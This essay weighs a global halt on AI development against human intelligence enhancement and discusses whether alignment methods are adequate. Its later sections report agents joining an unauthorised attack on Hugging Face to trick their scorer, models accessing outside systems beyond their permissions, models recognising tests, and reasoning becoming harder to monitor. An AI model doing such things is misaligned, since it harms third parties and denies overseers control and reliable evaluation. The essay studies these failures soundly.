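At first, a halt would require inspectors in large data centres, which would affect few people directly. But the draft by Scher and colleagues includes monitoring of researchers and a ban on publishing, which would seriously restrict freedom of speech. If training methods kept improving anyway, officials would eventually have to monitor powerful home computers too.

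Defenders of a halt can point out that international inspectors have monitored nuclear material for more than fifty years without a world government or a global police state. This comparison works well for the early years of a halt, while forbidden training still requires thousands of expensive chips, but badly for the later years, because billions of people own computers and hardly anyone owns enriched uranium. The danger of intrusive surveillance therefore grows as the halt lasts longer and as research controls fail.

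A few governments could also gain too much power. With their vetoes in the draft's Executive Council, the United States and China could block any change to the limits on everyone else's AI training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes schemes that would spread this power more widely by giving the signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. No single government could then race ahead unnoticed, but each could threaten to switch off the others' AI in an unrelated dispute.

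These dangers have to be compared with what would happen without a halt. A dictator today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out his orders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. An unchecked race might therefore produce the tyranny that Belrose fears from a global pause. The paper also notes that AI could help preserve checks on power if many people had access to it.

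Bostrom argues that enforcing a halt tightly carries some risk of leading towards a global totalitarian system, while enforcing it loosely favours cheats. A short halt aimed at a few hundred large data centres would largely avoid this dilemma, but an effective halt lasting decades would face it unless governments could control better methods and chips without monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

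### The benefits that would come later

The most direct objection to a halt is that people would die while they waited. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, when refusing it is also dangerous. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and restore the old to youthful health.

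A halt would harm some people more than others. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country could wait twenty years for an Alzheimer's cure, but someone who already has the disease could not. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon. He also mentions that a halt could cause a recession, and that people in a stagnant economy may start to see politics as a fight over a fixed stock of resources. Humanity would also have to face other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without help from more advanced AI.

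Any halt would lead to some deaths that stronger AI would have prevented, and a well-enforced halt would lead to more of them than a poorly enforced one. Nobody knows how many there would be. MIRI's draft allows specialised medical AI, so under it these would be only the deaths that required more capable general-purpose AI to prevent.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares share the hope of a wonderful future with superintelligence. They deny that the choice is between having the benefits now and never having them. In their view, people who rush will get no benefits, because the AI will kill them. This reply depends on their confidence in that outcome. If superintelligence is likely to go well even without a halt, waiting would lead to deaths that it could have prevented, in return for a smaller gain in safety. And if a halt became permanent, as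 Bostrom fears it might, people would never get the benefits.

Bostrom's case also depends on considering only people who are alive today. He leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper he included them and found that even a very long delay could in theory be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

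Bostrom does not rule out a halt. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards highly capable AI and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it fully. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. His objections apply most strongly to a halt that starts early and has no end date, the kind MIRI proposes.

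## The case for enhancing human intelligence first

A halt would give alignment researchers more years, but it would not make them better at alignment. MIRI's researchers worked on the problem for about two decades before largely losing hope of solving it in time. Bostrom expects progress during a halt to slow once researchers have learned what they can from existing models. If the problem is too hard for the people working on it, proponents of a halt have to explain how the extra years would be used. One answer is to raise a generation of more intelligent researchers.

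### Why more intelligent researchers might succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their online supplement. They think people could in principle solve alignment, but that nobody alive is good enough at telling a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they tried to turn lead into gold. Their mistakes were recoverable, and chemists eventually learned better, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such chance to recover from mistakes with a superintelligence.

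Their example of a better way to do science is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising and would stop expecting unworkable ideas to succeed. They want enhancement mainly to improve people's judgement about which ideas are right.

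Intelligence may not bring that judgement. Isaac Newton was about as intelligent as anyone in his century, yet he spent years on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they mean people much more intelligent than Newton, but then their claim is about people who have never existed.

Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people because they would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and therefore much the same social motives. Nobody can say that an AI capable of solving the problem would share those motives.

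Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, researched alignment for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, and now works on human enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence matters most for problems that allow only one attempt. People facing such a problem have to work out from theory much of what they could otherwise learn by experiment, and that takes more intelligence. People who merely want to build a powerful AI can keep failing until something works, so he expects enhancement to help safety more than it helps reckless AI development.

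He also borrows a test from Bostrom. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would make an AI catastrophe more likely should ask whether less intelligence would make one less likely. If the answer is no, the present level would have to be the best possible one, which would be a strange coincidence. But some people would answer yes, since less intelligent humans would presumably have taken longer to invent the computer chip.

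### Enhancement after a halt, or instead of one

Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing human intelligence during a halt on AI development. They write that it is not "a plan that can run alongside AI development", because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades of work and could not win a race against AI companies. They consider it the most promising of several things to try during a halt, and invite people who dislike the idea to support the halt anyway.

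Others think enhancement is a better use of effort than campaigning for a halt, because governments may never agree to stop, whereas biologists can make progress without a treaty. They also argue that a halt only postpones the problem unless it ends with a solution.

Benson-Tilsen comes closest to this second view. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he calls enhancement "the only way forward for humanity". But in *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), he ranks a pause or slowdown as the top priority, and adds that people will still need a way out in the long run. He is arguing about where extra money and talent would do the most good. Whether he is right depends on how much each method could raise intelligence, and how soon.

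### Choosing among embryos

The only method already in use is embryo selection. In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and can read each embryo's DNA before choosing which to implant. It can then calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait, estimated from their association with it in studies of hundreds of thousands of people. *What embryo selection can't do (yet)*, by nayafia, reports that companies have sold such tests since 2019, mainly to assess disease risk. Parents could also use a score for IQ, an imperfect but convenient measure of intelligence.

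The expected gain from implanting the top-scoring embryo, compared with an average one, is

gain = m(n) × 15 × √(r² / 2)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score captures. The formula halves r² because the genetic variance among siblings is half that among unrelated people. m(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each extra embryo soon adds very little.

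*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated the IQ gain from selecting embryos, using simulated embryos made by combining the genomes of real people. The polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ in a group of young Greek men. That implies a standard deviation of 2.2 points among the embryos, and a gain of 3.4 points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten. The simulations gave a gain of about three points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the usual number from one round of IVF.

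Five years earlier, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos, which requires a genetic score that captures half of all the variation in IQ. Their excellent score was hypothetical, while Karavani and colleagues used an existing one. MIRI's *New Paper* quotes Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that embryo selection alone would probably have no drastic effect on society within fifty years.

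Scores have improved since 2019, and Benson-Tilsen cites one that captures more than 12% of the variation. Geneticists disagree about how much more the scores can improve. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit for common genetic variants at about 33%. Sasha Gusev's blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 14%, using comparisons between siblings.

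The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

| Score | Variation captured | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Cited by Benson-Tilsen | 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| Gusev's limit | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Gwern's limit | 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Assumed by Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

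Gusev's limit is the more relevant one for choosing between embryos. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of Karavani's team, explains that part of a score's accuracy comes from picking up people's ancestry and the homes their parents provide. Embryos from the same couple share both, so the score is worse at telling them apart. For the same reason, the 12% score would probably achieve less in a clinic than the table suggests. Scores that included rare variants might eventually exceed Gusev's limit.

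Parents also want other things for their children. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the screening company Herasight discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. The result for any one child is also very uncertain. In one example from Karavani and colleagues, which assumes a much more predictive genetic score than the one they used, the best of ten embryos has an expected IQ of 106 but about a one in four chance of falling below 100.

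Small gains in IQ can matter at the top of the range. If embryo selection raised everyone's IQ by six points, about 3.5 times as many people would exceed 145. But if parents used it for only 1% of births, the number would rise by about 2.5%. Today's embryo selection will not produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### Repeated selection and editing

Much larger gains might come from repeating the selection in a laboratory. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make new embryos. They would repeat this several times before anyone became pregnant. Each cycle would achieve as much selection as a human generation in a small fraction of the time. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with the first description of the current method, in 2009.

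Benson-Tilsen favours a related method that selects among dividing cells. He estimates that it could raise a cell's polygenic score by ten standard deviations within a few months, for roughly $100,000. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 standard deviations. If the score captures a ninth of the variation in IQ, each standard deviation of score adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, or five points. Ten would add 50 points, or 31 with the score that Karavani and colleagues used.

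This calculation assumes that the effects of the variants keep adding up far beyond the range geneticists have observed. Karavani and colleagues mention an extraordinarily tall basketball player whose score for height was a little over four standard deviations above average. Nobody has observed a person with a score ten standard deviations above average for any trait. Some variants that are harmless in ordinary numbers might be harmful when so many are combined.

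Evolution gives another reason for caution, which Benson-Tilsen calls Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but did not, the change probably had some disadvantage. He replies that some old disadvantages no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious burden for people short of food, but most people today could eat more.

Even 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, would fall short of his original goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion is that intelligent by chance. To reach that level, the child would also need exceptional parents, or scientists would need a better score. His later essays set a lower goal of 30 to 50 points.

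Gene editing would reach the same goal by changing genetic variants directly. Each variant has a tiny effect, so scientists would have to change a great many of them, and each change risks damaging the DNA. Editing stem cells is more practical than editing an embryo, because a laboratory can grow many cells, discard those with errors and edit the rest again.

Both routes need a cell that can grow into a healthy baby, which requires the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Scientists do not fully understand what that state is or how to produce it in a cultured cell, and Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. One guess, in a comment on his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), is that researchers could overcome the technical problems in five to ten years with $200 million to $1 billion. According to *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), the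 Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 to the whole field of human enhancement, at most 2% of that $200 million.

### Enhancing adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid the years of waiting for children to grow up. One such method might be editing the genes in a living person's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is two to three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. But many of the relevant genes have their effect in childhood, and nobody knows how to deliver the edits to enough cells without doing damage. He doubts the effect would be large.

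A brain–computer interface would have to do more than deliver information, because a person can already take in information quickly by reading a screen, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* It would have to connect with the person's thoughts and skills, and nobody knows how the brain encodes them. Benson-Tilsen thinks it might work better to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons adapt to the connection on their own. Linking parts of one brain would probably take more than a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand and use electrodes that kill more neurons than they record.

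Brain emulation means scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Scientists partly understand what a neuron does within a second, but they know very little about the slower changes that thinking also depends on. A simulated mind could run faster than a living one, and people could copy it, so an emulation with distorted values would be dangerous much as a misaligned AI would be. Even a partial success might teach developers how to build a misaligned AI. Benson-Tilsen worries more about this danger than about the technical difficulty. One reader of his overview thought emulation was closer than he suggested, citing a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039.

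Drugs, brain training and better sleep do not interest him, because at best they help people reach their usual peak more often. *FAQ*, a post on methods with small effects, adds that good evidence that a method raises general intelligence at all is hard to find. Anyone who had that evidence could probably strengthen the method.

### Twenty years to raise a researcher

The most promising methods are also slow. In a discussion under Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay, Riccardo Zucco objects that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen answers that 15 to 20 years might be enough, since von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about age 20. Adults would need less time, though he suggests that even an adult who suddenly became smarter might take ten years to master a new field.

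| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | When the technology might be ready | When enhanced people might start research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | 3 to 6 | Now | In 16 to 26 years |
| Repeated selection, or editing of stem cells | 30 to 50 | In 5 to 10 years, with far more money | In about 20 to 35 years |
| Editing adult brains | 30 to 45 at most | Unknown | Up to ten years after treatment |
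| Brain–computer interfaces | Unknown | Unknown | Up to ten years after surgery |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | Unknown | Soon after the first success |

If a strong method of enhancing intelligence were ready in 2034, the first children enhanced by it would turn 20 in about 2055. They might then need decades more to solve alignment. Amodei's proposals for pacing AI would gain a few months, or a year or two at best, which is too little time for this plan.

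Benson-Tilsen thinks the effort is worthwhile even if AI will probably arrive first. He estimates that if enhanced researchers provided a way out in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by around one percentage point. The extra speed helps only if a superintelligence would otherwise arrive between those two dates.

Whether his estimate holds depends on how soon superintelligence is likely to arrive. Suppose it has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and a 50% chance of arriving within 15 years. The chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50 is then 2^(−40/15) − 2^(−50/15), or about 5.8%. If the enhanced researchers then had a one in five chance of preventing a catastrophe, the earlier date would reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points, close to his figure. But if superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, the reduction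 is only 0.06 percentage points.

In March 2026 he argued that nobody should be more than 80% confident of artificial general intelligence within 15 years, but that was before the acceleration that Amodei reported in September. If the acceleration continues, the case for enhancement without a halt gets weaker every month, whereas the acceleration would hardly matter under an enforced halt of fifty years. So people who prefer enhancement to campaigning for a halt are relying either on AI being slow to arrive or on other people's campaigns succeeding.

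Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhancement could help sooner by showing that humanity can cure diseases and make discoveries without gambling on AI. This seems optimistic, because AI companies can sell their products today and the promise of brilliant scientists in the 2050s is unlikely to stop them.

Narrow AI might shorten the wait by speeding up the biological research, though it could not make children grow up any faster. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow AI for medical research, so this work could continue during a halt.

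### Whether they would make AI safer

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously and has written a long essay on it. He distinguishes research that depends on huge training runs from theoretical research that people can do with ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up theoretical research more, because that research depends on difficult ideas instead of money and chips. Governments would also find theoretical research hardest to detect.

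He adds that capabilities work is easier to divide among many people than alignment work. One team's new training method can improve another team's model, while progress in alignment often requires each researcher to understand a long series of earlier results. MIRI gave the same reason for being unsure whether repeated embryo selection would make AI safer or more dangerous.

If this is right, the size of the enhancement matters a great deal, because many slightly cleverer people would help capabilities more than alignment, while a few extraordinary people might help alignment more. Ordinary embryo selection, the only method available now, produces slightly cleverer people.

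Benson-Tilsen replies that sufficiently intelligent researchers would see the danger and refuse to build the AI. He notes that most people who lead AI development do not want to kill everyone, and that someone who vividly grasps the consequences finds them harder to ignore. One of his readers objects that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are doing anything about the risk. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* presumably understood the danger better than most people, but they went on working at AI companies.

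An enforced halt would partly answer the objection by closing off the large training runs and most of the well-paid jobs. But Scher and colleagues admit that their inspectors would struggle to notice a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers. Enhanced researchers would be the most likely to have such an idea, so if a halt depended on them to solve alignment, its enforcers would also need to watch them closely.

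People with enhanced intelligence might be clever without being wise. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. The comparison is partly apt because scientists can select only for what they can measure, and they can measure IQ much more easily than patience or humility, which alignment research also needs. He answers that good judgement is partly an intellectual skill, so greater intelligence should improve it too. Intelligence may help people foresee consequences, but a person can foresee harm to others and not care about it.

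Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent only gradually, and work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions suit adult volunteers, but nobody can check the character of an embryo, and a child selected for intelligence might choose music over alignment research. Zucco suggests selecting for empathy as well, but concedes that somebody would then have to define moral improvement.

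### Safety, law and unequal access

Heritable changes affect people who cannot consent to them, and their descendants too. Scientists don't know what else most IQ-linked variants do. The Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of autism and anorexia. Selecting the best of ten embryos would shift those risks only slightly, but a shift nine times as large might not be safe. The only real test is to let the children grow up, so a careful programme would begin with small changes and wait. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay expects this to take two generations, or about fifty years.

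Screening embryos is legal in the United States, but most countries with rules on editing embryos for reproduction forbid it. After He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Someone who favours enhancement because an AI treaty seems politically hopeless would therefore have to change the law on heritable editing in at least one country, against strong opposition.

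The public is more supportive of using the technology for medical purposes than for raising intelligence. In a survey of about 1,400 people, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* found that 81% approved of screening embryos for the risk of cancer. Benson-Tilsen roughly estimates support for using reproductive technology to raise intelligence at 30%. He thinks preventing disease is by itself a strong justification for the technology. Some of his readers oppose it. One, writing as huw, argues that promoting such ideas recalls the racist eugenics of the last century, drives people away and damages charitable work in poor countries. Benson-Tilsen says that he opposes eugenic policies and that each couple should be free to decide for themselves.

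Access would be unequal at first. IVF is expensive and physically demanding, and genetic scores predict IQ considerably less accurately for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies used European volunteers. Another reader, titotal, fears that people in a country that adopted enhancement would look down on neighbouring countries that did not. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone, partly for this reason. He expects enhanced children to vary so much in ability and background that they would not form a separate class.

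Open access to enhancement conflicts with the aim of keeping it from people who would build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "crack team" of enhanced researchers working under careful supervision, which would limit that danger but concentrate great ability in one institution. Benson-Tilsen considers restricted access largely unworkable and morally dubious, so his version would enhance future AI developers along with everyone else. He therefore relies more than Yudkowsky and Soares do on the hope that intelligent people will choose not to build a superintelligence.

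## How inadequate the methods are, and how much risk justifies a halt

People who want a halt, a slower pace or smarter researchers all think that present alignment methods are not good enough, but they mean different things by this. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that the methods will fail on a superintelligence. Many researchers think only that the methods may well fail. The weakest claim is that nobody can show the methods won't fail. Each claim supports a different policy, and people can easily argue for the weakest and then draw a conclusion that requires the strongest.

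### Three versions of the premise

If present methods will certainly fail, nobody should build a superintelligence with them. Its potential benefits wouldn't matter, because nobody would live to enjoy them. Opponents of a halt could still argue that governments can't enforce one, but hardly that it would give up too much.

Few people are that certain. Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls such confidence premature. Nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned superintelligence would overthrow humanity, or what people will do before one exists. Extinction follows only if all three answers are bad. Someone who gives each bad answer an 80% chance, given that the earlier answers are also bad, gets a 51% chance of extinction. To get 99.5%,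 they would have to give each bad answer a chance of about 99.8%.

If alignment methods may well fail, the case for a halt depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how far a halt would reduce that risk, and what would be given up by halting. "May well fail" could describe a 10% chance of catastrophe or a 60% chance, and these may call for different policies. Two people who agree that the methods may well fail could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to halt development or slow it down.

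The claim that nobody can show the methods will work is the easiest to defend. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and considers that a generous description. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

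This claim gives no probability of failure, so it leads to a halt only if we also accept that developers must show a system is safe before they build it. Regulators already apply a similar rule to medicines, requiring a drug company to supply evidence that its product is safe rather than requiring others to prove it harmful. Applied to AI, the principle would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. A developer that could not make one would have to stop. This might amount to a halt if nobody could make a safety case for anything stronger than today's models, but a developer could continue as soon as somebody could.

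Amodei's position is closer to MIRI's than it looks. One of his reasons for continuing is his belief that developers can build AI safely, and he adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So he accepts that a company should not build AI if nobody can make it safe, but he thinks developers can.

But his promise covers less than a supporter of a halt would want. It binds only Anthropic, and it applies only if safe AI turns out to be impossible. MIRI doesn't think safe AI is impossible either. Yudkowsky thinks people could in principle align a superintelligence but may need decades to learn how. Even if someone at Anthropic came to agree with him entirely, the promise as worded would not require the company to stop.

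Its practical weight is also uncertain. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's revised scaling policy had dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The policy now states only what the company would do if its leaders changed their minds.

### What went wrong in 2026

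The July break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious known failure of alignment. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) compares OpenAI's account of it with an independent one. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies of its agents on a hacking test. Of these, 1,196 found a message board that agents had been using without permission since May, and 533 joined the attack. About 50 declined, which suggests that the agents could tell it was wrong. OpenAI noticed signs of trouble three times but dismissed or failed to escalate them.

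The independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had only six days, and they relied heavily on AI to analyse what the agents had written. Leech and Fraser consider that AI unreliable, which is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers.

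OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how to trick the program that scored them, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. If impossible tasks bring out this behaviour, developers could prevent some of it by writing better tests. But an agent that attacks other people's computers when it gets stuck is not aligned, even if it behaves well the rest of the time.

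The incident also counts against one argument for rejecting the premise altogether. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, dismisses their case as thought experiments without evidence. It argues that language models only predict text, and that any goals come from ordinary software that engineers write around them. But no engineer at OpenAI wrote a goal of deceiving the scorer. Because the break-in did little damage, it doesn't count against the review's other main objection, that markets and societies would hold even a superintelligence in check.

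According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems four times. All four incidents happened in security tests in which the model was told it had no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left it with one. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It then found the fourth in transcripts that search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant and found no other case as serious.

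That is a very low rate, though a company that uses Claude to look for misbehaviour by Claude may miss some of it. Faulty setup also doesn't fully explain the misbehaviour. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

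### How well outsiders can check

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around oversight.

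Anthropic has seen no sign of severe hidden misalignment, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that goes through the argument claim by claim, explains that this is reassuring only if the models are bad at hiding it. If they are good at it, several of the other claims fail at the same time.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

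The review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report and did not test the models again, so the review is an expert opinion on how good Anthropic's argument is. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A second review gave METR far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.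 Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but models may need to write less of it as they improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and states that "Alignment is not solved". Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

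Researchers can look inside the model instead. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough yet to be the main defence.

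Lindsey also gives urgent practical reasons for the change, such as the need to find out why models misbehave, and the statement describes a team's priorities rather than the results of an experiment, so it is not a plain admission of failure. Still, a complete theory of what goes on inside a model was one of the things that might have let developers get a superintelligence right on the first try. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from the same ambition a year earlier.

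The more practical approach does produce results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and others on the DeepMind team, describes an example from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers found the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This only partly repaired the test, so the true rate could be higher.

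### What present models can reveal about superintelligence

Bad behaviour in a present model is better evidence about the future than good behaviour. If a training method leaves a dangerous fault in today's models, it will probably leave faults in stronger ones too, unless somebody finds the cause and removes it. A model that behaves well may have the goals its developers intended, but it may instead have recognised the test or lack the ability to do anything worse. METR relied mostly on this last explanation when it agreed that the risk was low, and by definition that explanation would not apply to a superintelligence.

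Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much better subjects, but they still can't take over the world, so nobody can observe what one would do if it could.

For the same reason, no experiment on present models can establish that the methods will fail on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies instead, and Kraus points out that other analogies look more hopeful. Evolution gave people a taste for ice cream, but no engineer was there to stop it halfway, check the results and change the procedure. Nuclear weapons developed from explosives that were already deadly, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants, though this comparison was stronger when Kraus made it in December 2025 than it is now.

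How well lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones depends on how gradually AI changes. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and behaviour "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its risk report. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

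The evidence from 2026 therefore establishes that nobody can show present alignment methods will work. It is also good evidence that they may well fail, because developers failed to prevent dangerous behaviour in systems much weaker than a superintelligence. It neither strengthens nor weakens the claim that they will fail, which still rests on a theoretical argument that some well-informed people find convincing and others don't.

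### When waiting is worth it

Someone who thinks the methods may well fail has to compare the risk of going ahead with the risks and costs of waiting. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Waiting T years is better than going ahead if

(1 − p₁) × (1 − h)^T × (1 − cT) > 1 − p₀

Here p₀ is the chance that building a superintelligence now ends in catastrophe, and p₁ is the chance if people wait T years to build it. The yearly hazard h is the added chance, for each year of waiting, of some other disaster that advanced AI would have prevented, such as a war or an engineered disease. The yearly loss c is the share of the benefits that people lose for each year they wait. The rule assigns a value of 0 to a catastrophe and 1 to a safe superintelligence today.

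Suppose the wait is ten years, h is 0.5% and c is 0.2%. If waiting would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, the left side is 0.95 × 0.951 × 0.98, or 0.885, and the right side is 0.80, so waiting is clearly better. If the risk is only 5% now and would fall to 3%, the left side is 0.904 and the right side is 0.95, so waiting is worse.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and the rule can't tell anyone whether the risk is 5% or 50%. It is useful for seeing which disagreements matter. With the same hazard and cost, a ten-year wait has to reduce the risk by the following amounts:

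| Risk of going ahead now | Waiting wins if the later risk is below | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No level is low enough | – |
| 10% | 3.4% | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 14.2% | 5.8 points |
| 50% | 46.4% | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 94.6% | 0.4 points |

The higher the present risk, the less a halt has to achieve to be justified, so somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can support one without much confidence that the extra time would lead to a solution. If the risk is below about 7%, a ten-year wait is worse than proceeding, even if it would remove the risk from AI completely. Between these extremes, the case for a halt depends on what researchers would achieve in that time, so an optimist about alignment research during a halt has more reason to want one than a pessimist does.

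The loss from waiting, c, depends on whom one counts. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, so someone who considers only people alive today, and expects a safe superintelligence to prevent every death, might set c at about 0.75%. Waiting is then still better in the first example, by 0.836 to 0.80. Someone who also counts the many future generations could set c close to zero, but waiting would still be worse in the second example because of the hazard alone.

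The hazard of waiting deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the first example, waiting is the better choice only if h, the hazard of waiting, stays below about 1.5% a year. A government that secretly built a superintelligence during a halt would add to that hazard, and a war over a suspected data centre might too. A poorly enforced halt could therefore be worse than no halt, even for somebody who puts the present risk at 20%.

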